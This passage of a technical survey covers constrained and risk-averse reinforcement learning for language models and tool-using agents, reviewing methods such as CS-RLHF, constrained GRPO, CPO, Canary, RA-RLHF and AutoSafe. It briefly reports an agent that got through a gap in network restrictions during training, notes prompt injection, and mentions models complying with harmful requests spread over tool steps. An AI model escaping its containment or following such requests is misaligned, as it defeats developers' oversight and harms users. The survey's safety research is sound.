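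The difficulty is that people compare answers for helpfulness or for harm, and nobody has comparisons for the combination $r - \lambda c$. Du and colleagues therefore train a first model, $\pi_{\hat r}$, on the helpfulness comparisons and use its probabilities in place of the reward. They then train the policy $\pi$ on the harm comparisons. The original model cancels out of their training loss, and for each pair of a safer answer $y_s$ and a more harmful answer $y_h$ the loss simplifies to

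$$-\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_s)}{\pi_{\hat r}(y_s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_h)}{\pi_{\hat r}(y_h)}\right]\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the drift penalty. This is ordinary DPO on the harm comparisons, starting from the helpful model. The multiplier sets how far the policy may move away from that model, and a larger $\lambda$ lets it move further for the sake of safety.

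In the full algorithm, people label fresh answers as safe or unsafe after each round, and the results are used to update $\lambda$. Du and colleagues prove that with enough rounds, labels and varied preference data, the output is close to the best policy and nearly stays within the limit. This output is a policy drawn at random from all the rounds, but a developer would normally deploy the last one. The proof also doesn't cover policies with a fixed set of parameters, which they leave for future work.

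Fresh labels are expensive, so one of the two practical versions fixes $\lambda$ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. This version runs on a single GPU and scores well, but with a fixed penalty it no longer enforces a threshold. The other version starts from the model trained at $\lambda = 2$ and updates $\lambda$ using Safe RLHF's published cost model. It did considerably better after less than an hour of extra training on four GPUs, but it needs a third model again.

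Pandit and colleagues also fix $\lambda$, but they keep the threshold. Their method, CS-RLHF, charges only for the part of the average cost that lies above the limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi) - \lambda \max\big(J_C(\pi) - d,\ 0\big)$$

On the disk-space task, this removes the choice between extremes. With any $\lambda$ above 2, the best policy deletes immediately in exactly half of its runs, because the penalty applies only above that rate, where it exceeds the gain from deleting. The developer only needs to make $\lambda$ large enough, rather than find an exact value.

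The theory requires a very large penalty weight, $\lambda$. If rewards are at most $R_{\max}$, Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy exceeds the limit by no more than $\epsilon$ when $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, because the penalty for a larger breach would outweigh any possible gain in reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, guaranteeing a breach of no more than 0.001 takes a $\lambda$ of 1,000. In practice they use "a fixed moderate $\lambda$" and don't calculate $R_{\max}$. On the same scale of rewards, a $\lambda$ of 10 would guarantee only that the average cost exceeds the threshold by no more than 0.1, which is a loose bound when costs run from 0 to 1. They report that, in tests with different values, a reasonable $\lambda$ was enough for high safety. The word "certifiable" in their title applies to the theorem, not to these experimental results.

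Human evaluators preferred CS-RLHF in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. CS-RLHF also replaces Safe RLHF's cost model with a classifier trained on absolute safety labels, so we can't tell from this result how much of the improvement came from the penalty. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method also enforces safety only on average.

### Constraints under GRPO

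GRPO creates a problem that PPO does not have, because it usually divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analysed what happens when a developer adds multipliers to it. The obvious method combines everything into one score for each run, $S = \lambda_R R - \sum_k \lambda_k C_k$, and then normalises $S$ within the group. Let $Z_R$ and $Z_k$ be the reward and the $k$-th cost after each has been normalised separately, and let $\sigma$ be a standard deviation within the group. The value that GRPO assigns to a run is then

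$$A = \frac{\lambda_R\,\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}\,Z_R - \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma_S}\,Z_k$$

The weights that training applies therefore differ from the multipliers because they also depend on how much each quantity varies in the group. They all share the denominator $\sigma_S$, which depends on every multiplier.

Suppose that in one group the reward has a standard deviation of 0.1, a deletion cost has a standard deviation of 0.5, the two are uncorrelated, and both multipliers are 1. The effective weights are then 0.20 on reward and 0.98 on deletion. If the deletion multiplier doubles, its effective weight rises only from 0.98 to 0.995, while the weight on reward halves to 0.10. A privacy constraint in the same group would also lose about half its weight, although its multiplier hasn't changed. In a group where no run deletes anything, reward keeps a weight of 1. Raising the deletion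 multiplier has therefore changed the balance between reward, privacy and deletion across prompts in a way the developer did not choose.

Girgis and colleagues repair this by normalising first and combining afterwards:

$$A = \lambda_R Z_R - \sum_k \lambda_k Z_k$$

In the example, doubling the deletion multiplier now doubles the weight on deletion without changing the other weights. The implementation also makes the multipliers sum to 1, so raising one still reduces the weight on the rest, but in known proportions.

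The repair doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian, as the paper acknowledges. In a group of eight runs with a single violation, the violating run has a normalised cost of 2.65. If four of the eight violate, each violating run has a normalised cost of 1. So $\lambda$ no longer sets a constant penalty per violation. This is less of a problem because the multiplier still responds to the raw violation rate and keeps changing until that rate reaches the threshold.

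They first tested the method on a 10 by 10 grid in which an agent had to reach a goal, avoid lava on 20% of the tiles, and keep its battery above 10%. The limit on the rate of each violation was 0.01. With the repair, training was steadier across five random seeds, and the violation rates rose towards the limit as the multipliers adjusted. Without it, both rates fell almost to zero early and stayed there, although the multipliers were small. The unrepaired method therefore did not follow the developer's limit, and in a test with only the lava constraint it also ended with worse performance on the task, though someone who cares only about avoiding lava might still prefer it.

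The driving test used a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters that plans a car's path for the next four seconds. Girgis and colleagues required at least 99% compliance on collisions, staying within the drivable area, and direction of travel. The results on real test scenes, where higher is better, include a version with fixed weights that they chose after looking at the model's weaknesses:

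| Method | No at-fault collision | Within drivable area | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| GRPO with chosen fixed weights, normalised separately | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalised first | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.721 | 0.737 |

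Although the fixed weights put 80% of the emphasis on staying in the drivable area, compliance fell below its starting level. Adjustable multipliers raised it substantially, so the experiment supports using constraints rather than hand-set penalties. However, the limits set in training did not hold on the test scenes, where the repaired method had at-fault collisions in 4.3% of cases and left the drivable area in 7.2%, against a target of 1% for each. On a second set of synthetic scenes, which require the car to recover from a bad position, PPO-Lagrangian had the better overall score, 0.536 against 0.516.

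In the mathematics test, Girgis and colleagues trained models to solve school word problems, rewarding short answers and treating correctness and two formatting rules as constraints. At 3 billion parameters, the model trained with the repaired method got 80.2% of problems right, compared with 75.1% for the unrepaired method and 64.2% for PPO-Lagrangian. At 7 billion, the model trained with the unrepaired method shortened its answers to about 120 tokens and got 73.1% right, while the one trained with the repaired method used 257 tokens and got 88.7% right. PPO-Lagrangian was slightly better at this size, with 89.1%. These results show that the multipliers can stop a language model from sacrificing one goal for another, but they do not concern harm, and none of the three tests involved a language model calling tools. *SafeDojo* (2026) has since adopted separate normalisation for a model that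 controls a robot.

### Violations along the way

A policy that meets its risk limit at the end of training may have broken it thousands of times along the way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against confusing Lagrangian training with a hard safety filter, because the policy can violate constraints while the multiplier is still adapting. In an isolated sandbox, those violations destroy only test data. They matter when training involves live systems or when a developer stops training while the policy is above the limit.

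Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep every intermediate policy within the limit. Their algorithm, CPO, has no multiplier that slowly builds up from past violations. It predicts the effect of each update and chooses the best update that should satisfy the constraint. In simplified form, it looks for a change $\Delta$ in the parameters that solves

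$$\max_{\Delta}\ g^\top \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + b^\top \Delta \le d, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta \le \delta$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are the directions in which reward and cost increase fastest. The second condition keeps the new policy close to the current one, $\pi_k$, because the predictions are reliable only nearby. $H$ measures how strongly a change in parameters alters the policy's behaviour. Before accepting an update, CPO checks it against estimates of reward and cost and shortens the step if necessary. If no nearby policy satisfies the limit, CPO takes a recovery step that aims to lower the cost.

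Achiam and colleagues proved that an idealised version of the update improves reward and satisfies the constraints. The practical algorithm approximates it, and they say only that it satisfies constraints approximately. For the practical version, the theory gives a worst-case bound on the breach:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,a$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later costs and $a$ is the largest amount by which the new policy's actions are expected to change future cost in any situation. With typical values of $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the breach could be as large as $1{,}400\,a$. The bound is real, but it is far too loose to reassure anyone about a particular system.

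CPO limits an average, and Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, extend it to value at risk. Their algorithm, Canary, limits the probability that a run's total cost exceeds $c$. It doesn't count the runs above $c$. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds that probability for any distribution with mean $\mu$ below $c$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$P(C \ge c) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (c-\mu)^2}$$

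To guarantee a violation rate of at most 2%, the mean cost must be at least seven standard deviations below $c$. This is very cautious. The policy that deletes immediately has a mean cost of 1 and a standard deviation of about 10. It exceeds a cost of 50 in only 1% of runs, so it satisfies the 2% limit. Canary would still reject it, because seven standard deviations above its mean is about 71, which is above 50.

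Tangri and Calliess compared the methods on three simulated control tasks with a 2% limit: a walking robot with a battery budget, a robot avoiding hazards, and a small icy grid. In this comparison CPO used the violation rate as its cost. Each cell gives the average violation rate over the second half of training, with the reward in brackets:

| Task | PPO, no limit | CPO | PPO with Lagrangian CVaR limit | CPO with CVaR limit | Canary |
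|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | 69.4% (1,321) | 3.0% (203) | 4.8% (48) | 3.8% (123) | 0.2% (81) |
| Hazard avoidance | 51.2% (69.0) | 6.0% (12.1) | 4.5% (7.3) | 1.5% (6.4) | 1.1% (4.0) |
| Icy grid | 30.8% (1.00) | 4.1% (0.96) | 35.4% (1.00) | 2.0% (0.93) | 1.6% (0.67) |

CPO greatly reduced violations but exceeded the limit on all three tasks. Canary stayed within the limit on average, and in at least 87% of its 30 training runs on each task, but earned less reward than CPO on every task. The CVaR algorithms failed to enforce their own constraint. A limit on the average of the worst 2% of runs is stricter than a limit on how often runs exceed $c$, so a policy with a violation rate of 4.8% could not have satisfied the CVaR limit. On the icy grid, the Lagrangian version did no better than having no limit.

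The averages leave out the first half of training, when the worst violations are likely. In a separate set of runs on the icy grid, with a higher cost limit, Canary's violation rate was near 35% before it fell. Canary's theoretical bound doesn't help either, because it grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and Tangri and Calliess did not discount costs in their experiments.

Canary's advantage also depends on most runs having some cost. The walking robot uses battery power at every step, so each run helps estimate how close the policy is to the limit. When an agent deletes files immediately, 99% of its runs cost nothing, so the mean and variance both depend on the same few disasters that a simple count of violations would use.

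## How can training reduce failures that are rare but severe?

A policy gradient estimates from sampled runs how each of a model's weights should change to improve the objective. When the objective is an average, every run contributes to the estimate, and nearly every run on the disk-space task is harmless. A CVaR policy gradient uses only the worst runs.

### Updating on the worst runs

Training first runs the current policy $n$ times and records the total cost $C_i$ of each run. It then sorts the costs and finds $\hat v$, the sample estimate of VaR, which marks off the worst fraction $\alpha$. Runs that cost $\hat v$ or less drop out. Every other run gets a weight equal to the amount by which its cost exceeds $\hat v$, and the update makes its actions less probable in proportion to that weight. In terms of costs, the gradient is

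$$\nabla\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(C_i-\hat v)_+\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

The inner sum is the direction that would make the actions of run $i$ more probable, so training moves the weights the opposite way.

Suppose a policy deletes files immediately in 100 runs and destroys data once, at a cost of 100. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the VaR estimate $\hat v$ is 0, so only the disaster counts, with a weight of $100/(0.05 \times 100) = 20$. The gradient of average cost would give it a weight of 1. When the fraction of runs with any cost is below $\alpha$, CVaR equals the average cost divided by $\alpha$, so using it is the same as making the penalty on average cost 20 times larger. When ordinary runs also have costs, as slow backups do, the two objectives differ in more than scale because the CVaR gradient ignores those costs.

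The update pushes the policy away from bad runs but discards the good ones, so a policy that handles a situation badly may never learn from the few runs that went well. To address this problem, Greenberg and colleagues introduced CeSoR in 2022, a method that increases risk aversion gradually. Chaudhary and colleagues later adapted its schedule for language models.

### Risk-averse RLHF

Chaudhary and colleagues object that an average constraint lets good outputs offset bad ones, and they point out that it also requires a second learned model. Their method, RA-RLHF, uses a single existing reward model and treats a low reward as the bad outcome. In each iteration, the language model completes 128 prompts, the reward model scores the completions, and PPO updates the language model on the lowest-scoring ones.

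This procedure simplifies the formula above. PPO compares each completion with an estimate of its expected reward, so it can still reinforce the better completions within the tail. Liu and colleagues describe RA-RLHF as taking CVaR separately for each prompt, but the published algorithm ranks completions from many prompts together, so completions from hostile prompts make up much of the tail.

To make sure training includes successes, Chaudhary and colleagues start from a model already fine-tuned on positive text and use the whole batch at first. For a film-review task with $\alpha = 0.4$, the first 30 of 194 iterations use all 128 completions. The number of completions used then falls steadily, to 90 at iteration 107 and 52 at iteration 185, so only the last ten iterations train at the chosen risk level. For a task based on Wikipedia comments, with $\alpha = 0.2$, the number reaches its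 minimum of 26 at iteration 274 of 288.

The model had to continue a film review in a positive tone, or continue a Wikipedia comment or a passage of web text without toxic language. The main experiments used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The scores below are averages over the hardest prompts in samples of 5,000 test prompts, with standard deviations across three training runs in brackets. Higher scores are better.

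| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.47 | −1.16 (0.37) | −0.44 (0.51) |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.53 | 1.69 (0.03) | 2.06 (0.06) |
| Web text | 1.15 | 2.56 (0.08) | 2.83 (0.05) |

GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, also improved on the film reviews, from −1.51 with RLHF to −1.11 with RA-RLHF, but this result comes from a single training run that covered 70% of the data.

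The improvement is consistent, but "tail" here means difficult prompts, and the table does not report the worst completions. The failures are also hardly rare, since the average RLHF score on hard film-review prompts is negative. For the film reviews and Wikipedia comments, the same classifiers supplied the training reward and graded the test. The results therefore support training on hard cases more than they support any claim about rare, severe failures.

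RA-RLHF also raised the average score over all prompts, from 4.29 to 4.58 on web text. This is surprising, because RLHF optimises the average directly and should do at least as well if both methods reach their optimum. Perhaps the model learns more per update from hard prompts, or RA-RLHF moves it further from its starting point. RA-RLHF also made the model somewhat less fluent. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on the film reviews. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average film-review score from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

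### Risk at every token

RA-RLHF scores finished text, whereas Ra-DPO, the nested method of Zhang and colleagues, controls drift from a reference model token by token. An ordinary drift penalty looks at the gap between the log-probabilities that the two models assign to each possible next token, and averages these gaps. Ra-DPO replaces the average with a risk measure $\Phi$, such as CVaR, that puts more weight on the largest gaps, and adds up the results over the answer:

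$$D(x,y)=\sum_t \Phi_{z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi(z\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\big(u-\kappa\beta\,[D(x,y_l)-D(x,y_w)]\big)$$

where $u$ is the usual DPO comparison, $\beta$ is the strength of the drift penalty and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the risk term. In the better-performing version, training treats $D(x,y_w)$ as a fixed baseline, so the extra term mainly limits drift on rejected answers.

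On AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, this version had a length-corrected win rate of 55.7%, compared with 44.7% for DPO and 53.0% and 52.2% for two token-level methods that use the ordinary average. This suggests a modest benefit from the risk measure, though none of these results measures harm. The evaluation is also probably a weak test of quality, because it relied on a 12-billion-parameter open model and most of the small trained models beat a version of GPT-4.

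*Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, adds harm as a cost. Its method, RSA, keeps separate reward and cost values for each token and limits the cost. It applies the risk measure to the costs of the continuations that could follow a token. A token that usually leads to harmless text but occasionally to dangerous instructions therefore gets a worse score than its average cost would give it.

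RSA avoids updating the policy and a Lagrange multiplier together by aligning the model in two steps, first for reward and then for safety. It takes this idea from SACPO, the method that Wachi (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, introduced. The reason it works is easiest to see without the risk measure. With a drift penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy for a combined score $r-\lambda c$ is proportional to

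$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp\!\left(\frac{r-\lambda c}{\beta}\right)=\left[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta}\right)\right]\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda c}{\beta}\right)$$

The expression in square brackets is, up to a constant, the policy that results from training on reward alone. A developer can therefore train that policy first and then adjust it for safety. Du and colleagues' two-stage version of DPO depends on the same factorisation.

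Zhang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of RSA improves reward at every update while staying within the cost limit. In tests on text generation and multi-turn conversations, they report that RSA made models very helpful and safe, with far fewer unlikely but severe responses.

The risk level in a nested measure is hard to choose because the caution compounds at every token. At $\alpha = 0.05$, an answer of 200 tokens would be judged almost entirely by the worst text the model could produce. CVaR at 5% on the whole answer can multiply the probability of any answer by at most 20. To stay within that limit, a nested measure would need a risk level of about 0.985 at each token.

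### One model for several risk levels

RA-RLHF fixes $\alpha$ before training, so a developer who wants another level of caution needs another model. The risk-conditioned model of Liu and colleagues takes $\alpha$ as an input. During training, the algorithm draws a prompt and a risk level together and samples several answers. A small network predicts a threshold $\eta$ for that pair, and each answer gets the score

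$$u=\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}(\eta-G)_+$$

where $G$ is the answer's reward minus its drift penalty. All answers above the threshold score the same, so the policy gains nothing by making a good answer better. At $\alpha = 0.1$, an answer that falls short by 1 loses 10. The threshold network trains at the same time. Its updates raise $\eta$ when less than a fraction $\alpha$ of answers fall below it and lower $\eta$ when more do. In most tests, this method did better than RA-RLHF even when both trained a separate model at each risk level, so discarding everything outside the worst runs may be wasteful.

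Stating the risk level in the prompt gave weaker control than using it to adjust the model's weights. The default version adds five small sets of attention weights and mixes them according to $\alpha$. For Pythia-70M, a model with about 70 million parameters, this increased the parameter count by 1% and training time by 8%.

Liu and colleagues trained the model at risk levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at levels in between. The table shows the average harmlessness score (higher is safer) among the worst 20% to 80% of answers, measured with the cost model from the Safe RLHF project.

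| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-RLHF trained at 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| RA-RLHF trained at 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| A separate RA-RLHF model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| One risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

Training on the worst 10% instead of the worst 90% raised the worst-20% score from 5.57 to 8.48. This score measures the worst answers directly, so it is better evidence than the RA-RLHF results are that a tail objective changes the tail. The single model nearly matched the separately trained ones. When another language model judged safety, the separate models won between 52.5% and 56.4% of comparisons with it, so sharing one model made answers slightly less safe by this measure. Liu and colleagues report comparable results for models with 2.8 and 8 billion parameters.

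But the table gives little reason to want an adjustable level. The model trained at a fixed level of 0.1 scores within 0.06 of the adjustable one in every column, which is less than the variation between training runs. The test measures only harmlessness, so it can't show how much usefulness the fixed model loses by being cautious. The film review results hint at such a trade-off. For the worst 80% of completions, the fixed model scored 0.79 and the adjustable one 0.90, but the standard deviations were about 0.2.

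The lowest risk level used in training was 0.1, which corresponds to the worst 10% of runs. A failure that happens once in 1,000 runs makes up only 1% of those. The theoretical guarantee covers levels between the lowest and highest used in training, so it would not apply if a user set this model to 0.01.

### Uneven scores and harder questions

An answer can also fail badly on one goal while doing well on the rest. *RVPO* (Reward-Variance Policy Optimization) addresses this by penalising differences between the rewards for a single answer. It combines $m$ rewards with a soft minimum, which in its standard form is

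$$S=-\frac{1}{k}\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{-k r_j}\right)\approx \bar r-\frac{k}{2}\operatorname{Var}(r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward and a larger $k$ gives more weight to the lowest one. Suppose an answer scores 1 on 16 criteria and 0 on safety. The average is 0.94, which looks excellent, but with $k=5$ the soft minimum is 0.55.

*RVPO* reports better overall scores on medical and scientific reasoning with up to 17 rewards judged by language models. It also tests tool calling with rule-based constraints, on models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The method measures variance between goals within one answer, so it doesn't give extra weight to rare runs. If an agent deletes the only copy of some data in 1% of runs, those runs score 0.55 instead of 0.94, but training still averages them with the other 99%.

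Risk measures also have uses outside safety. *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to improve reasoning. A verifier scores each mathematical answer 1 or 0, and GRPO gets no training signal from a question when every sampled answer is wrong, because every score equals the group's average. RiskPO's objective gives extra weight to the lowest scores, normal weight to the middle and none to the highest. Since one answer can only score 0 or 1, it adds up scores across a bundle of questions to get a wider range.

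Ren and colleagues report that RiskPO outperforms GRPO in mathematics, code generation and reasoning about images, whether the model has one attempt or several. They argue that attention to low scores keeps the model exploring. The objective treats wrong answers as the bad outcome and does not account for harm. If an agent's reward measured only task completion, training with such an objective could make the agent more persistent, even on tasks it should abandon.

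Bundling doesn't solve the problem of rare violations either. At a 1% violation rate, 80 agent runs have a 55% chance of containing at least one violation, whether or not they are grouped into eight bundles of ten.

### How often training meets the failure

Reweighting works only if the failure occurs in the sampled runs. If 1% of runs contain a violation, a GRPO group of eight runs has a $0.99^8$, or about 92%, chance of containing none. The policy learns nothing about violations from such a group. Even with 64 runs per group, 53% of groups would contain none.

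If a failure has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance that it never appears in a batch of 10,000 runs is $0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 37%. RA-RLHF's entire training on film reviews used 24,832 completions, so at a constant rate such a failure would have appeared two or three times on average.

A smaller $\alpha$ gives more weight to the few failures that appear without producing more of them, which makes each update noisier. Constraints have the same problem. Suppose a developer allows violations in 1 run in 10,000 and measures the rate on batches of 1,000 runs. When the policy is exactly at the limit, about 90% of batches contain no violation, and the rest show at least ten times the true rate. The Lagrange multiplier would drift down for long periods and then jump. Successful training also leaves fewer failures to learn from. When the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, the expected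 number of failures in a batch of 1,000 runs falls from ten to 0.1.

Verifying the result takes just as much computation. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 runs without a failure, the smallest $n$ for which $0.9999^n \le 0.05$. If one failure occurs during the test, the developer needs about 47,000 runs in total. At ten minutes per run, 30,000 runs take 5,000 hours of agent time, although many can run in parallel. Further training changes the policy, so the developer then has to start the count again.

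### Making rare failures less rare

A developer can record a penalty for behaviour that often precedes harm. In the disk-space task, every deletion without a backup would be penalised, whether or not the data turns out to matter. Groups that contain both careful and careless runs then give a useful training signal, even if no run lost data.

Setting this graded cost equal to the expected loss understates the risk. Suppose careless deletion has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 100, so its expected loss is 1. Its CVaR at 5% is 20, but replacing the occasional loss with a certain cost of 1 reduces the CVaR to 1. Careless deletion then appears no riskier than making a backup, which also has a cost of 1. To keep the original CVaR, the developer would have to set the graded cost at 20, which requires estimating the rare event's probability before training. Graded costs also reflect only the warning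 signs the developer had in mind. They penalise the deletion of files that really were temporary, and they miss disasters that begin in some other way.

Developers can simulate hazards so that they come up more often in training, without changing the penalty for causing harm. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits. If half of the folders in a test environment hold the only copy of something important, a policy that deletes carelessly will produce both losses and harmless runs in more than 99% of groups of eight runs.

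Simulation can also greatly reduce the number of test runs needed. Suppose irreplaceable folders appear in 1% of real tasks. To keep the overall failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the agent must fail in less than 1% of the tasks that contain them, and about 300 runs on such tasks without a failure are enough to show this with 95% confidence. This assumes that irreplaceable folders are as rare as estimated, that the simulated ones resemble real ones, and that there is no other important source of failure. Training on frequent hazards also tends to make the agent too cautious, because if half the folders in training are dangerous, it learns to expect the same in real tasks. It may instead learn to recognise whatever makes the simulated folders look artificial.

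Importance sampling corrects for the inflated frequency. If $p$ is the real probability of a situation and $q$ is its probability in training, each run gets the weight $p/q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[C]=\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{p}{q}\,C\right]$$

If tasks involving irreplaceable folders make up 20% of training tasks and 1% of real ones, their runs get a weight of 0.05 and all other runs get about 1.24. These weights keep the average correct, while the developer sees 20 times as many dangerous situations. CeSoR includes a component that samples difficult conditions more often. Chaudhary and colleagues include such a weight when they present the CVaR gradient, but RA-RLHF uses only the gradual schedule. The Wikipedia-comment task had 30% toxic examples in training and 50% in testing, with no weights to adjust for how often real users write toxic prompts.

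Importance sampling is unbiased when $p$ is known, but for an agent $p$ is usually unknown. If the real share of irreplaceable folders is 3%, the weights above understate their contribution to harm by a factor of three. Importance sampling works best for things the developer controls, such as the choice of task. Applying it to the model's own token sampling is much less practical, because a run's weight is then the product of one ratio per token. If each ratio is only 1.02, the weight after 500 tokens is about 20,000, and a single run can dominate the batch.

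The most direct approach is adversarial search, in which people or another model look for tasks that make the policy fail and add them to the training set. A search can find a dangerous combination of folder names, permissions and tool errors that random sampling would almost never produce. However, the results are biased toward the failures that the search method reaches most easily. Ten discovered failures may all be versions of one mistake, and a policy can learn to avoid that mistake while others remain. Developers also have to repeat the search as the policy changes. Since nobody knows how often the discovered situations occur in real use, developers can't calculate importance weights for them. The situations are useful training examples, but developers can't tell from the proportion of searches that succeed whether the policy fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary runs.

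## What changes when the model acts over many steps with tools?

Safe RLHF, RA-RLHF and most of their successors score a single piece of text, which does no damage until somebody acts on it. An agent's actions take effect immediately, and each one changes the situation the agent faces next. Harm can therefore arise in more ways, and it is harder to trace to a particular decision during training.

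### How harm arises during a run

*SafeAgent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that opens a file called tweets.txt and posts its contents to Twitter. Opening the file is harmless, and the user asked for the post. Harm occurs only if the file contains private or biased material, so a cost model that assesses each tool call separately has no basis for flagging either step. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) reports that models which refuse dangerous requests in a chat often comply when the same request arrives as a tool task, with its harmful purpose spread over several steps.

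Longer runs are riskier even when nobody intends harm. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a serious mistake and the mistakes are independent, a run of 50 steps has about a 4.9% chance of containing at least one. To keep that chance below 1%, the agent would need to lower the chance at each step to about 0.02%.

Some mistakes are also irreversible. An agent that writes faulty code can read the error message and try again, but it can't recover a file after deleting the only copy, so its caution has to come before the deletion.

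The damage from an agent's mistake may appear late or never. A training run usually ends with the agent's last action, but the owner of a deleted folder may not look for it until three weeks later, so the cost model records a zero. Even when the damage appears within the run, discounting reduces its weight. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a loss that appears 100 steps after the mistake counts for 37% of its size.

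Even if the cost arrives in time, the algorithm still has to identify which action caused it. This is the credit assignment problem. GRPO applies the same value to every action in a run, so when an agent takes 40 steps and one of them destroys data, the update makes the other 39 less probable too. These errors tend to cancel over many runs, because harmless steps such as listing a directory also occur in runs that go well. But this requires many runs that contain the destructive step, and there are few of those when failures are rare.

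Finally, an agent reads web pages, emails and files that strangers wrote, and any of them may contain instructions aimed at the agent, an attack called prompt injection. This makes any failure rate measured in training unreliable, because an attacker who finds one page that works can serve it to the agent every time.

### What training has to supply

The agent needs somewhere to make these mistakes without hurting anyone. Zhou and colleagues use a language model to simulate the tools, which takes few resources and can't damage a real system, though the simulated results may differ from what real tools would return. *SafeDojo* similarly trains robots with a video model that predicts what the camera would see after each action, so collisions during reinforcement learning happen only in predicted frames. A safety model estimates the chance of contact at every step. Training averages the estimates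 for the 16 riskiest steps in each run and uses a Lagrange multiplier to push the mean of that figure across runs below 0.2. This keeps a long stretch of safe movement from hiding a short collision, but the constraint still averages over runs.

*SafeDojo* completed simulated tasks without a collision 8.25 percentage points more often than the strongest alternative. When obstacles were in positions not used in training, it was only competitive with the best method trained without a world model.

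A sandbox with real tools is more realistic than a simulation, but it has to contain the agent. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, and OpenAI stopped the affected training run, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

Training also needs cost labels for whole runs. If the correct outcome is recorded, a program can compare the agent's final decision with it. Otherwise, developers usually rely on a language model judge that reads the whole run, including the tool results. The tool results matter because, for example, whether it was harmful to post the tweets in a file called tweets.txt depends on what the file contains.

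The agent also needs an alternative to carrying on. Suppose that deleting a folder without checking completes the task in 99% of runs, for a reward of 1, and causes a loss $L$ in the other 1%. If asking the user ends the run with no reward, asking is better only when $L$ exceeds 99, but a reward of 0.9 for asking lowers that threshold to 9. An agent that earns 0.9 for every question will soon ask about everything, so developers also have to penalize needless questions.

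### Training on safe actions and preferred runs

AutoSafe, a method by Zhou and colleagues, creates training examples from simulated risky situations. It starts with a set of tools and a kind of harm, such as data loss or a privacy breach. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, writes a user request that could lead to that harm and then simulates the tools while the agent works. When an evaluator, also GPT-4o, judges the agent's next action unsafe, AutoSafe saves the history up to that point. Another copy of GPT-4o explains the problem, and the agent tries again until the evaluator accepts its action or the attempts run out. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the agent to produce the accepted action from the saved history.

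Training used 500 generated requests. On 50 test scenarios based on ToolEmu, an existing set of risky tool tasks, GLM-4-9B acted safely 36% of the time before training and 78% after. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 20% to 58%. Adding safety requirements to the prompt without training raised the rates only to 38% for GLM-4-9B and 28% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Zhou and colleagues also repeated each scenario five times and counted only those in which the agent was safe every time. GLM-4-9B still scored 76%. If its failures had been independent across attempts, a 78% chance of being safe on each attempt would have given about 29% over five. The remaining failures must therefore come almost entirely from particular scenarios that the agent gets wrong nearly every time. A CVaR objective that treats each prompt separately would give those scenarios no extra weight. The agent ran at a fairly low sampling temperature,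 which makes repeated attempts more alike and probably explains part of the pattern.

AutoSafe trains on safety data but has no risk objective. Its loss rewards imitating accepted actions and includes no penalty for risk and no risk threshold. It also covers only the dangerous step, not the earlier choices that led to it. The test scores don't measure usefulness, so an agent that did nothing could score 100%.

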